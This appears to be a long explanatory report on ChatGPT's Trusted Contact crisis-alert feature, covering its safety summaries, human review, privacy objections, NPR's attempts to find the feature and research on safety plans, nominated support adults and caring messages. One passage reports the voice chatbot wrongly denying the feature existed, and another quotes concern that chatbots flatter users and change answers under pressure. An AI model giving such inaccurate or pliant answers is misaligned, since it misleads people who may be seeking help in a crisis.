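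Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when the model should write a note, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The company did not publish the decisions, so users don't know whether "a limited time" means days or months.

OpenAI tested the update on difficult conversations that imitated high-risk cases and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply. In single long conversations, performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Those gains presumably come from other training announced in the same post, since the summaries carry information between chats. Across several conversations, the performance of GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

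OpenAI again left out the starting rates, but the percentages limit what they could have been. If the share of safe replies rose by half, it started at no more than 67%, since it can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the share started at 50% or lower. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. By the same reasoning, it had been failing in at least 28% of cases spread over several chats. In October 2025, OpenAI had put ChatGPT's reliability in long conversations at over 95%, so the new tests must have been much harder.

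In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could reflect small errors in many summaries or serious errors in a few. Serious errors would be worse, because a summary that wrongly recorded a suicide plan could affect ChatGPT's replies for as long as OpenAI kept it. OpenAI did not mention any way for users to read or correct the summaries. In everyday chats, it found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them.

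OpenAI presented the summaries as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies and did not connect them to the alerts. If the automated monitoring also used them, it might catch a danger that builds up over weeks and isn't visible in a single chat. But then a model's paraphrase of something Ruth wrote a month ago could affect whether her brother gets a message.

### Objections, and OpenAI's replies

Human review means strangers read things some users have told nobody else. OpenAI disclosed that its staff review some threatening conversations and may alert the police. The Indian business news site Storyboard18 then reported that this had rattled users who believed no human would see their chats. Sceptics pointed to Sam Altman's remarks that ChatGPT should feel as private as talking to a therapist or a lawyer.

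OpenAI replies that Trusted Contact limits who reads what. A small, trained team sees a conversation only after the software has flagged it and warned the user, and the contact sees none of it. These are real limits, and they apply to people who chose to enrol. But the warning appears after Ruth has written the words, and OpenAI does not mention a way for her to refuse the review at that point. It also does not specify whether the reviewers read only the flagged conversation or can look at earlier ones.

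The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, helps explain why the opt-in matters so much. Under this theory, passing on information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about a pain expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not an employer. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to judge when AI companies may report users to the police without being asked. By the same reasoning, Ruth's consent makes an alert to Colin easier to justify than a call to the police.

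Cheon and colleagues exclude alerts to friends and family, which they say mainly lead to care, but several of their conditions are still relevant to Trusted Contact. These require that a human review each case, that the company share only what is necessary, and that users can learn in advance which facts decide the outcome. Trusted Contact meets the first two but not the third.

It is unclear from OpenAI's policies whether a flagged conversation could be shared with police, as well as the user's contact, when only the user is at risk. Cheon and colleagues compared the public policies of six American AI companies in October 2026 and found that only OpenAI's safety notices limited police referrals to risks to other people. However, OpenAI's privacy policy still allows it to share information with governments for the safety of users, among other purposes. OpenAI does not state whether the safety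 notices or the privacy policy takes precedence.

Some alerts will be wrong, since software that looks for something rare raises many false alarms and reviewers make mistakes too. In comments to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Nimesh Desai, a senior psychiatrist, questioned whether an algorithm can capture the nuances of disturbed thinking. NDTV hoped the reviewers would understand Indian and other cultures. In its public descriptions of the feature, OpenAI does not say where the reviewers work or which languages they read.

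Even clinicians who know the patient predict suicide poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A clinician may rate a patient as low-risk shortly before she acts on thoughts she never expressed, or as high-risk when she is no longer in acute distress.

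OpenAI concedes that "no system is perfect" but says a trained person reviews every alert before it goes out. The alert also warns that it may be wrong. This is a reasonable reply as long as mistakes do little harm, which will often be the case. Colin calls, Ruth explains that she was working on a short story, and both are a little embarrassed. A false alarm does more harm if he panics and sends the police to her door, or if, after three false alarms, he pays less attention to the fourth alert. The worst error is a missed crisis, which human review can't correct because the reviewers see only what the software has flagged.

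The contact may also be the wrong person. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child safety experts evaluate chatbots, cites Trusted Contact as an example of routing people to human support. But it warns that a guardian who monitors a user could violate the user's privacy or "even be the perpetrator of harm". The study is about young people, who can't use Trusted Contact, and adults choose their own contact. But some adults live with people who control them. A violent husband could insist that his wife name him, and an alert would then tell him that she may be suicidal.

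OpenAI advises users to choose someone they can be honest with and trust to respond with care, and it doesn't share their chats with the contact. Its advice on choosing a contact doesn't discuss coercion. A user can remove a coercive contact at any time, but OpenAI then notifies that person. Such a notice might have prompted Colin to call his sister, but it could put this woman in danger.

Someone who was a good choice of contact may not remain one. Samir Parikh, who directs mental health services at the hospital group Fortis Healthcare, told NDTV that a therapist judges when and how to involve someone else, ideally with the patient's consent. Ruth consented months ago, and she and Colin may have quarrelled since. She also doesn't control when OpenAI contacts him. She can replace him if she remembers that he is her contact.

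NDTV's larger worry was that people will stop being honest with a chatbot if they know it might alert a parent or spouse. It compared ChatGPT to a "mandatory reporter", which is misleading because the feature is off by default, but the worry is plausible. Saltz and Leibowicz write that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. Cheon and colleagues cite research on government surveillance, which found that after Edward Snowden's revelations people viewed privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles less often and searched less for terms they thought might interest the authorities. They acknowledge that this is only an analogy, and it fits alerts to a brother less closely than reports to the police.

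OpenAI doesn't answer this objection directly, but the feature's design partly addresses it. The message goes to somebody the user picked, and anyone who dislikes the idea can leave the setting off. Trusted Contact should therefore not silence people who never enrol, provided they understand that it is off. Enrolled users have more reason to hold back. After one warning, Ruth knows roughly what triggers the system, and next time she may choose milder words, switch to voice or use another company's chatbot, in which case Colin would not be alerted. If she stayed with ChatGPT but hid how she felt, it would also have less information to base its replies on.

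### What OpenAI has not published

Saltz and Leibowicz describe suicidal risk as a range, from self-injury without suicidal intent, through a passive wish to be dead, to active thoughts, planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. OpenAI has not said where on this range a "serious safety concern" begins, so Ruth can't know whether writing that she would rather not wake up tomorrow could trigger an alert, or whether she would have to describe a plan.

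One reason to keep the rule vague is that users who knew it exactly could word their messages to avoid triggering it. For police reports, Cheon and colleagues propose that companies disclose the kinds of fact that decide a case but keep the detection algorithm secret. OpenAI could similarly list, in general terms, what its reviewers look for. Some users would still evade detection, but others would be better able to decide whether to enrol.

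OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no figure. It has not published how many conversations the software flags, how many alerts the reviewers send, how many of those alerts prove mistaken or how often reviews take less than an hour. Error rates would be hard to establish because OpenAI learns that an alert was wrong only if somebody reports it, and its help pages offer contacts little more than a general invitation to give feedback. The number of alerts and the review times should be much easier to find, since OpenAI's own records would normally include both.

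The Sona trial shows that such figures can be published without revealing anyone's conversations. Glasner and colleagues reported that 172 of the 650 participants (26.5%) in its second phase set off at least one risk alert within 30 days. Those participants had clinical symptoms, so the rate among ChatGPT's users must be far lower. Without a comparable figure from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell even roughly how many alerts Trusted Contact sends.

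## August and September 2026: NPR looks for the feature

NPR's interest in Trusted Contact began with its story about Sophie Rottenberg. In the radio version, broadcast on 27 July 2026, health correspondent Rhitu Chatterjee explained how the feature worked. Chatterjee replied "We don't know yet" when the presenter asked whether it was helping people at risk.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila wrote that the company had seen "good adoption for this optional feature". In the written version of the story, published in August, NPR reported that OpenAI had not shared how many people had opted in or how much use the feature was getting.

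"Good adoption" could mean very different numbers. If ChatGPT has a billion weekly users and one in a thousand has enrolled, that is a million people, which a company could fairly call good for a setting less than three months old. But if people at risk enrol at the same rate as everyone else, only about 1,500 of the 1.5 million who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week would have a contact for OpenAI to alert. If one in a hundred has enrolled, it would be 15,000. People who have been through a crisis before may be quicker or slower to enrol than others. It is also unclear whether Raila was counting everyone who had filled in the form or only those whose contacts had accepted.

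OpenAI does publish figures about other optional settings. On 14 September, the day NPR's second report appeared, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced a new default for ChatGPT's health feature, which usually lets ChatGPT use connected health data without asking each time. OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70% of the feature's users already allowed this.

### What NPR tried

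Chatterjee returned to Trusted Contact in the report of 14 September, just over four months after the feature's release. She knew about it from her own reporting, but ChatGPT had never told her, her editor or several other users about it.

Megan Lim, an NPR producer, then opened her first ChatGPT account on her phone, and the onboarding did not mention Trusted Contact. She asked the chatbot about the feature aloud, and it suggested that she was thinking of another app. When she pressed it, it corrected itself and added that users have to set the feature up beforehand. That was accurate, but it would be little help to someone asking in the middle of a crisis.

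Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who had read Rottenberg's chat log for NPR, tried setting up the feature and found it simple once she had begun. Whiteside has spoken of her own struggle with suicidal thoughts as a young adult, which makes her closer to the intended user than most testers would be. But she is also a suicide prevention specialist who already knew what the setting was for, so she was unlikely to have trouble with a short form.

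OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet cover voice conversations, and that in typed chats the chatbot "may" suggest enrolling when it detects suicidal distress.

NPR's claim that the feature is hard to find could mean that the setting is deep in a menu, that users don't know it exists, that ChatGPT doesn't bring it up, or that ChatGPT can't describe it when asked. OpenAI would have to fix each problem differently, and NPR has much better evidence for some than for others.

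### Where the setting is

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety* gives directions for finding the feature on a computer and on a phone. On a computer, the user clicks the profile name in the bottom-left corner, opens Settings and goes to the Trusted Contacts menu. On a phone, the user taps the profile name, scrolls to App Settings and selects Trusted Contact.

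That is an ordinary place for a setting. People choose the chatbot's voice at the same level of the menu, and the selfies that ChatGPT keeps for trying on clothes are one level deeper, under Personalization, as OpenAI said when it introduced them. Whiteside's trial is the only part of NPR's test that is relevant to the menu, and she had no trouble.

Some people still won't see the feature in Settings because it isn't available on workplace accounts or in some countries. They may not be able to tell whether it is unavailable to them or just easy to overlook.

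The setting also applies to only one account. On 30 October, OpenAI began letting people stay signed in to two accounts in the phone app and switch between them, with separate settings for each. Someone who has named a sister as their contact on one account presumably has to name her again on the other. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention expert at Johns Hopkins, had already told NPR that nothing stops a person from using a different account without a contact.

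### Whether users know it exists

NPR has a stronger case here, but it showed only that ChatGPT had not told certain people about the feature. Some of them may have known about it anyway, as Chatterjee did, and other users may have heard her on the radio or read about the launch. Finding out how many users have heard of Trusted Contact would require a survey.

The handful of people NPR asked was also too small a sample to represent a billion users. If ChatGPT had told one user in five about the feature, and NPR had asked five users chosen at random, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of them had heard about it from ChatGPT. NPR's group was not random, since it included the reporter and her editor. If any of them used ChatGPT through a workplace account, OpenAI would have had no reason to tell them about a feature they couldn't use.

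Lim's one new account is better evidence than all of their recollections, because onboarding is mostly a fixed series of screens and newcomers usually see much the same thing. Onboarding could differ by device or country, and OpenAI often introduces changes gradually, so someone else who joined that week might have seen something different. But OpenAI's descriptions of the feature are consistent with Lim's experience. Its launch post said that users could add a contact from their settings and mentioned no other way to do so. When NPR asked, the company referred to suggestions made in moments of distress, not to onboarding.

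Including Trusted Contact in onboarding would have drawbacks. Someone who has just downloaded ChatGPT to plan a holiday may find a question about suicide jarring, and many people skip setup steps in a new app. OpenAI may also worry about the extra work for its human reviewers, though it has not said so. If 1% of a billion users enrolled and 0.15% of those needed a review each week, reviewers would have to read an average of about 90 conversations an hour. If everyone enrolled, they would have to read almost 9,000 an hour, and false alarms would add to both numbers. A company unsure of its capacity might prefer the feature to spread slowly.

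OpenAI could also mention Trusted Contact outside onboarding. In August 2026, the company told some paying users that their home page could show suggestions based on their past conversations, and it invited phone users to pick a sticker template from the home screen. It also reworked its recommendations for plugins, add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services, to make useful ones easier to find. On 21 September, a week after NPR's report, it began introducing a Privacy Center, a single page about memory, data use, connected apps and account security, with links to the relevant settings. OpenAI did not list Trusted Contact among the page's subjects.

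### Whether ChatGPT brings it up

NPR's August story said that ChatGPT "offers users the option" of storing the details of a person to contact in a crisis. Most people would take that to mean that ChatGPT asks them to add someone, though it could also mean only that the option exists. On the radio, Chatterjee had described starting the process herself by putting down her best friend's name. Her description fits what Lim found better than the written story does.

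NPR's reporting neither contradicts nor tests OpenAI's statement that the chatbot may suggest enrolling. The users whom ChatGPT had never told about the feature had presumably not typed anything that would prompt the suggestion. Lim spoke rather than typed, and NPR did not report a typed conversation in which a tester posed as someone in crisis.

However, OpenAI's earlier descriptions don't support it. In the launch post, OpenAI listed what ChatGPT does in sensitive conversations, including encouraging users to contact "trusted people in their lives". Raila gave NPR a similar list in August. Neither list includes a suggestion to set up Trusted Contact. OpenAI may have added the suggestion later or left it out of both lists. The usual advice to contact a trusted person also sounds so much like the feature's name that a user could read it many times without realising there is a setting to turn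 on.

OpenAI says the chatbot "may" suggest enrolling, but doesn't specify how often it does so or how serious the distress has to be. Outsiders could test this fairly easily by typing invented crisis conversations into new adult accounts and counting how often ChatGPT suggested enrolling. If it never did so in 30 conversations, the true rate would probably be below 10%. The testers would need to include both hints and explicit statements, because ChatGPT might respond to a stated plan but miss a remark about being tired of everything.

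Even if ChatGPT always suggested Trusted Contact to people in crisis, the suggestion would come late. Someone who sees it at eleven at night has to name a friend, and OpenAI can't send an alert until that friend, who may be asleep, accepts. The suggestion could still help in a later crisis, and someone who has just frightened himself may be more willing to name a contact than someone who has never needed one. But people who are well now, and could make the arrangement calmly, would never see it.

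### Whether ChatGPT can describe it

In June, OpenAI's help page gave only the path to the setting. By August, OpenAI was also inviting readers to ask ChatGPT to check the status of their contact or explain how to manage one. A few weeks later, ChatGPT told Lim that she might have the wrong app. The exchange is awkward for OpenAI because Lim was only trying to confirm that the feature existed, which is an easier question than the ones OpenAI had invited.

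The most likely explanation is that the voice model lacked information about Trusted Contact. A language model learns from text collected before its release, so it often lacks information about a recent product feature unless the company supplies it or the model looks it up. ChatGPT's voice feature had run on new models since July, two months after Trusted Contact launched. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), these models handle the conversation themselves and pass questions that need a web search to a more powerful model. If the voice model answered Lim without a search, its answer may have been a guess. If she had a free account, it would have used the smaller of the two voice models by default, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026).

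OpenAI's safety tests for voice were not designed to catch this kind of mistake. In one set, the company transcribed recordings from users who had agreed to share them, generated the model's replies and graded them for safety. The areas it named were self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, violence and sexual content. A friendly reply that wrongly said Trusted Contact did not exist could presumably pass all of these tests.

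ChatGPT may do better when users type than when they speak. If typed ChatGPT can check a user's contact status, as OpenAI's help page says, it presumably has access to the setting, which the voice version may have lacked. NPR's test doesn't show whether typing works better, because Lim spoke to the chatbot.

A single wrong answer is also weak evidence of how often the chatbot makes the mistake, because the same question can get different replies in different conversations. If the chatbot denied the feature existed only one time in twenty, NPR would have had a 5% chance of seeing the denial on its first try, so the mistake is probably more common than that. It could still be anything from occasional to nearly certain.

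The harm from such an answer depends on who is asking. Lim knew the feature was real, so she pressed the chatbot until it corrected itself. Someone who vaguely remembered hearing about it on the radio would probably conclude they had confused two apps and stop looking.

Pressing the chatbot isn't a reliable remedy, either. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR in August that general-purpose chatbots tend to flatter and please users instead of pushing back. A chatbot may therefore change its answer under pressure even when the user is wrong. ChatGPT's corrected answer to Lim was true, but an ordinary user would have had to open Settings to be sure.

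### The gap in voice conversations

A chatbot can confirm that a setting exists without monitoring anyone for danger, so the missing voice coverage does not explain the wrong answer Lim got. But that limitation, which OpenAI disclosed in its reply, could matter more than the wrong answer because it affects people who have already set up the feature.

OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT using Voice, Dictation and similar features, but it has not given a figure for Voice alone. Dictation turns speech into text before the user sends it, so the automated monitoring presumably treats it like typing. If so, whether an enrolled user is covered could depend on which button she taps. OpenAI did not mention the exception for voice conversations on its August help page, so she might not have known that she was unprotected when she spoke.

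It is hard to see why, in September, OpenAI still could not alert an adult's trusted contact about something the adult had said aloud to ChatGPT. Its voice software already checks both sides of a conversation for danger as people speak. It can steer the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. OpenAI states that the monitoring and review systems it uses for text also apply to the voice models. From July, the company could also notify parents when a teenager on a linked account said something aloud that showed signs of self-harm or suicidal intent.

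OpenAI's promise to warn enrolled users before anyone reviews their conversation may be an obstacle to extending the feature to voice conversations. People can talk to ChatGPT with the screen locked and the phone in a pocket, where they could easily miss a written warning. But the software can already interrupt with a spoken message, so OpenAI could probably deliver the warning that way. Until OpenAI extends the feature, if the software cuts off an enrolled user's voice conversation in a crisis, she may be given only a helpline number, and the person she named may not be alerted.

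After NPR's report, OpenAI added plugins to its voice feature on 23 September and new models and voices on 15 October. In its release notes up to 30 October, it did not mention bringing Trusted Contact to voice or any new way of telling users about it. The notes may not cover every change, and OpenAI could have adjusted ChatGPT's suggestions or answers without announcing it.

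## Whether naming a contact in advance helps prevent suicide

Making Trusted Contact easier to find is worthwhile only if naming a contact helps. The suicide prevention experts NPR interviewed thought it could, but they disagreed about how much and for whom. OpenAI gave no outcome data in its launch post or its replies to NPR, so outsiders can't tell whether enrolled users fare better in a crisis than other people. The nearest evidence comes from older programmes that share parts of its design. Some have good results, but they also require much more of the people involved.

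### What the experts told NPR

Ursula Whiteside was the most hopeful. Her charity runs peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt, and many members now occasionally turn to chatbots as well as to other people. Earlier in 2026, she and her colleagues held focus groups with members about how chatbots could be more useful. She told NPR that the members liked the idea of choosing a trusted person in advance, "while they were thinking clearly", for times when stress or suicidal thoughts became overwhelming.

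These people know what a crisis does to their judgement, so their opinion deserves weight. But Whiteside described the contact as "somebody that they could reach out to", which sounds more like the one-click shortcut OpenAI proposed in August 2025 than the alert it built. NPR did not report whether the members would also want OpenAI's staff to message that person. They had also already joined groups where people talk openly about suicide, which may be the hardest step. Whiteside thinks the feature could be especially helpful for people like them, who understand how human connection can help in a crisis.

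Arthur Evans of the American Psychological Association argued more broadly in OpenAI's launch post that social connection is "a powerful protective factor", especially in times of distress. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, agrees about connection but has more doubts about the feature. Calling connection a protective factor means that, across many people, those with close ties are at lower risk. Trusted Contact relies on a close tie the user already has and doesn't create one, so the loneliest users have nobody to name.

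Lockman told NPR that people who have never spoken about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to enrol at a chatbot's suggestion. People who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others, she said, and she isn't sure a chatbot can help them get past that. She also said ChatGPT can't reproduce the way a trained clinician helps a patient choose contacts. A patient might first think of a mother who panics or a friend who is struggling herself, and a clinician can ask about that before anyone sends an invitation. Even so, Lockman called the feature "another opportunity to provide human support and connection".

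Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins called Trusted Contact "kind of a small step in the right direction". She noted that a user can switch to an account with no contact. This is a good reason not to rely on the feature alone, but people can avoid almost any voluntary arrangement, just as they can leave a written plan in a drawer. She was also concerned, she told NPR in August, that an invitation the contact doesn't accept "could lead to additional interpersonal stress" and so make the user's mental health worse. ChatGPT's notice is vague, so an already unhappy user has to guess why the contact didn't accept.

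Wilcox's deeper complaint is that the feature leaves the responsibility with the user. She wants AI companies to work with crisis services such as 988, so that a trained person could join the conversation and ask what was going on. That person would know how to assess the danger, and a brother or friend usually doesn't. But they would be a stranger to the user, and OpenAI would need far more trained people for this than it needs to read flagged chats.

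### Why feeling like a burden matters

Psychologists call the belief Lockman described "perceived burdensomeness". It is central to the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed in 2005. In this theory, the wish to die comes from feeling both like a burden and cut off from other people, or "thwarted belongingness". *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* (2024) explains that, in the theory, a fatal attempt also requires having become used to fear and pain, for example through childhood maltreatment or repeated self-injury.

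The part of the theory about burdensomeness has held up best. *Perceived burdensomeness and suicidal ideation* (2026) cites extensive evidence that burdensomeness has a stronger and more stable link with suicidal thoughts than a lack of belonging does. *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk* (2026) found that each feeling was linked to the risk of suicidal behaviour when examined separately, but only burdensomeness was still linked to it when the two were examined together. The two feelings probably overlap considerably, since someone who thinks she is a nuisance to her friends is unlikely to feel that she belongs among them.

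That result only partly supports Joiner's theory, which requires both feelings. The study also measured everything at one time, so it can't show which came first. Feeling like a burden may lead to suicidal thoughts, or severe depression may cause both the feeling and the thoughts.

Still, these findings support Lockman's emphasis and complicate the argument from social connection. A woman can have a devoted family and still believe they would be better off without her. Asking her brother to be her contact may feel like putting another burden on him. ChatGPT may attract people who think this way, since not wanting to burden others was the most common reason users gave Varadarajan and colleagues for turning to AI. Those users chose a chatbot partly to avoid the conversation that enrolling requires.

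The belief that one is a burden may be weaker on a good day, which is the best argument for inviting a contact early. If Ruth, the invented user from earlier, invites her brother Colin while she is well and he agrees at once, she has some evidence that he doesn't see her as a burden. But if he declines or lets the invitation lapse, she may take that as evidence that he does. Wilcox's concern about invitations is therefore more serious than it first appears, because a refusal could strengthen the belief that makes people hide their suicidal thoughts.

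Whiteside and Lockman disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly talking about different people. Whiteside's group members have been through a crisis, have told others about it and want a way to prepare for the next one. Lockman is worried about people who, like Sophie Rottenberg, have told no one around them. The feature could work well for Whiteside's group members but reach few of the people Lockman is worried about.

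### Safety plans

The best-tested way of naming contacts before a crisis is the safety plan, which ChatGPT recommended to Rottenberg. In the standard version, the Safety Planning Intervention, a clinician and a patient write the plan together. Besides naming contacts, they list professional services and agree on steps to make the patient's surroundings safer.

Stanley and colleagues published the best-known study in 2018. They followed 1,640 patients who went to emergency departments at American veterans' hospitals with a suicide-related concern and did not need to be admitted. Some hospitals offered a safety plan and at least two follow-up phone calls, while others gave usual care. Over the next six months, 36 of the 1,186 patients who received the plan and calls (3.0%) showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 24 of the 454 who did not (5.3%). If the plan and calls caused the whole difference,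 they prevented suicidal behaviour in about one patient in 44. Patients who received them were also roughly twice as likely to attend at least one outpatient mental health appointment (*Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, 2026).

Stanley and colleagues compared hospitals that offered the safety plan with hospitals that did not, so differences in their staff or patients could explain some of the result. The study was not randomised, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (2025) describes it as a randomised trial. Nearly nine in ten patients were men, and all were treated in a health system for veterans.

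*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (2025), a later trial that used random assignment, compared 342 people leaving jail who were offered a safety plan and follow-up calls with 313 who received standard care. The planning group had 1.82 suicide events per person per year and the standard care group had 3.11, a 42% lower rate after adjustment. For suicide attempts alone, the rates were 1.06 and 2.35. These rates are extremely high, and few ChatGPT users are in a comparable situation. But random assignment makes it much less likely that the difference came from who was in each group.

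A programme in eight emergency departments combined special screening, help with a safety plan and periodic phone calls. Brown University (2017) reported that it lowered the relative risk of a new attempt by 20% among nearly 1,400 suicidal patients. Patients in the programme also made 30% fewer total attempts, including repeated attempts by the same person, than those who received standard care.

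When researchers pooled studies of safety planning in adults, they found a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour, with a plausible range from 20% to 59%. According to the National Elf Service, a British website that summarises mental health research, the plans did not clearly reduce suicidal thoughts, but only three of the studies, with 283 participants, measured them. Most of the studies followed people for six months. A plan may help people get through a crisis without making them feel less suicidal, and it would be reasonable to hope for the same from a trusted contact.

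The results for children and adolescents are weaker. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies of safety planning on its own and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. The studies had a moderate to high risk of bias, so they don't show that plans are useless for this age group. Trusted Contact is only for adults, so the adult evidence is more relevant to it. But the review covered plans without the other help that most of the adult programmes included, which is closer to what ChatGPT offers.

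Trusted Contact and a safety plan both ask people to choose someone before they need help. With a safety plan, the patient has to take out the plan and call that person, who may not know they are listed. Trusted Contact asks the contact to agree in advance and can reach them without a call from the user, which could help someone who would never make one.

In most other respects, Trusted Contact offers less than a safety plan, which covers much more than contacts. No clinician helps a ChatGPT user choose the person, and nobody calls a few weeks later to ask whether the arrangement still makes sense. The studies compared whole programmes with usual care, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from naming contacts.

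The phone calls may be important. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a 2026 review, found that safety plans seemed to work better as part of a wider programme, with calls, caring messages or coordinated referrals, than on their own. In the jail trial, staff aimed for at least four calls with each person in six months, but only 27% of the planning group completed that many, and the average was 2.4. The group still did much better than the people who received standard care. This suggests either that a few calls may be enough or that most of the benefit came from the planning session.

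### The Youth-Nominated Support Team

The programme most similar to Trusted Contact is an American one in which suicidal teenagers choose adults to support them. A trial of its second version enrolled 448 people aged 13 to 17 from two psychiatric hospitals between 2002 and 2005. All had recently attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts. The researchers assigned 223 to the programme plus usual treatment and 225 to usual treatment alone.

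Teenagers in the programme each nominated an average of 3.4 "caring adults" from family, school or the community. Mental health professionals, who had at least three years' experience and 12 hours of special training, planned with the family how to approach these adults, then invited them. The adults attended a session of about an hour on the teenager's difficulties and treatment, the warning signs of suicide, emergency services and how to talk with the teenager. For three months, the programme encouraged the adults to be in touch with the teenager every week, and staff called the adults weekly to offer support.

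The programme's early results looked disappointing. Teenagers in it reported fewer suicidal thoughts after six weeks, but the difference had gone by 12 months, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019). The programme also had no significant effect on depression or suicide attempts over that year. In 2014, CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates social programmes, rated it "No Effects".

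King, Arango and colleagues (2019) then checked national death records and reported the results in *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*. Eleven to 14 years after the teenagers entered hospital, 13 of those who had received usual treatment had died, compared with 2 of those in the programme. The death rate was 6.6 times as high without the programme, although with so few deaths the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.5 to 29. CrimeSolutions reviewed the new results in 2020 and changed its rating to "Promising", as it explains in *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II (YST-II)*.

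That is a remarkable difference for three months of phone calls and conversations. If the 15 deaths had been divided between the two groups by chance, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than one time in a hundred. But this calculation assumes that the researchers had planned from the start to compare deaths, which they had not. Arnold Ventures points out that they had measured several outcomes, so a striking result on one of them could be a false positive. *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality*, a summary from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center, also warns that the small number of deaths makes it very difficult to draw conclusions.

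Only four of the deaths were confirmed as suicides, three in the usual-treatment group and one in the programme. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Nine other deaths, all in the usual-treatment group, were related to drugs. Some of these may have been suicides that nobody could confirm, but they may also show that the programme helped in another way.

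One possible explanation is that the adults kept the teenagers in treatment, which the staff had asked them to encourage. According to CrimeSolutions, teenagers in the programme attended an average of 26.2 psychotherapy sessions in the first year, compared with 22.5 for the others, and 12.1% received outpatient treatment for drugs or alcohol, compared with 6.0%. However, those in the programme had also reported more drug use at the start, so they may have needed more treatment. Their higher drug use also makes it less likely that they had few drug-related deaths just because the group happened to include healthier people.

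It is encouraging for Trusted Contact that suicidal people were able to name adults who would help, and that those adults may have made a lasting difference. But the programme gave those adults much more support than OpenAI gives a contact. They learned about the teenager's problems at the start, whereas Colin may know nothing about Ruth's depression until an alert arrives. They were in touch every week, whether or not anything was wrong, and could call on a professional who knew the case. If one adult was unavailable, the teenager usually had others on the team, while a ChatGPT user has only one contact.

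How the programme invited adults is also relevant to Wilcox's concern. Its staff approached them, so the staff could explain the role and deal with an awkward refusal. OpenAI sends an automated email and leaves the user to do both.

The trial's participants were also too young for Trusted Contact, and all of them had just been in hospital. As far as these sources record, nobody has repeated the mortality result in the seven years since. Tundra Space's *Youth Nominated Support Team*, a copy of a trial registration, describes a study at the University of California, Irvine, that adapts the programme for people aged 12 to 25 at high risk of psychosis. The study, of 70 people, was due to finish in November 2026. It is much too small to settle whether the programme prevents deaths, because at the death rate King and colleagues found under usual treatment, about four of the 70 would die over more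 than a decade.

### Caring messages

Many suicidal people never reach a planning session. Only 35% of patients attend a follow-up appointment within a week of leaving hospital, and 55% within a month, according to *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (2026). Caring messages, also known as caring contacts, are meant for people who miss this follow-up care. A clinic sends them short notes that express concern and ask for nothing, not even a return to treatment.

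Jerome Motto, an American psychiatrist, developed the idea using letters. He and Alan Bostrom tested it on high-risk adults who had left a psychiatric hospital and then refused further treatment or failed to follow through with it. Those who received letters had a significantly lower suicide rate, according to *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents*. Such results are rare because most suicide prevention studies are too small to detect a change in deaths.

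Later results have been less consistent. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students* (2026) mentions some evidence that people who receive caring messages report fewer suicide attempts over a year, but says the findings on deaths and hospital visits are mixed. Clinics now often send the messages by email or text, and a text may mean less to people than a letter did.

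Another trial may help explain why the messages work, if they do. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* describes a plan to enrol 510 American veterans and service members who are under stress and measure whether text messages reduce their suicidal urges and their wish to die. The researchers will also ask whether recipients feel more connected and feel that they matter, which is close to the opposite of feeling like a burden. The published plan contains no results.

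Motto's letters are encouraging for Trusted Contact because they reached people who had turned down other help, and a few kind sentences seemed to be enough. But the letters went to the suicidal person, whereas an OpenAI alert goes to somebody else, and what the suicidal person receives depends on how that contact responds. If Colin writes that he is thinking of Ruth and she needn't reply, his text is much like a caring message. If he writes that OpenAI has told him she is suicidal and she must call him immediately, he is making a demand, and she may feel that she has caused trouble.

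The letters also arrived whether or not the recipient was in crisis, so nobody had to detect one. A friend could do the same without software by sending a short message every few weeks to someone who has been through a bad time.

### Alerts sent by software

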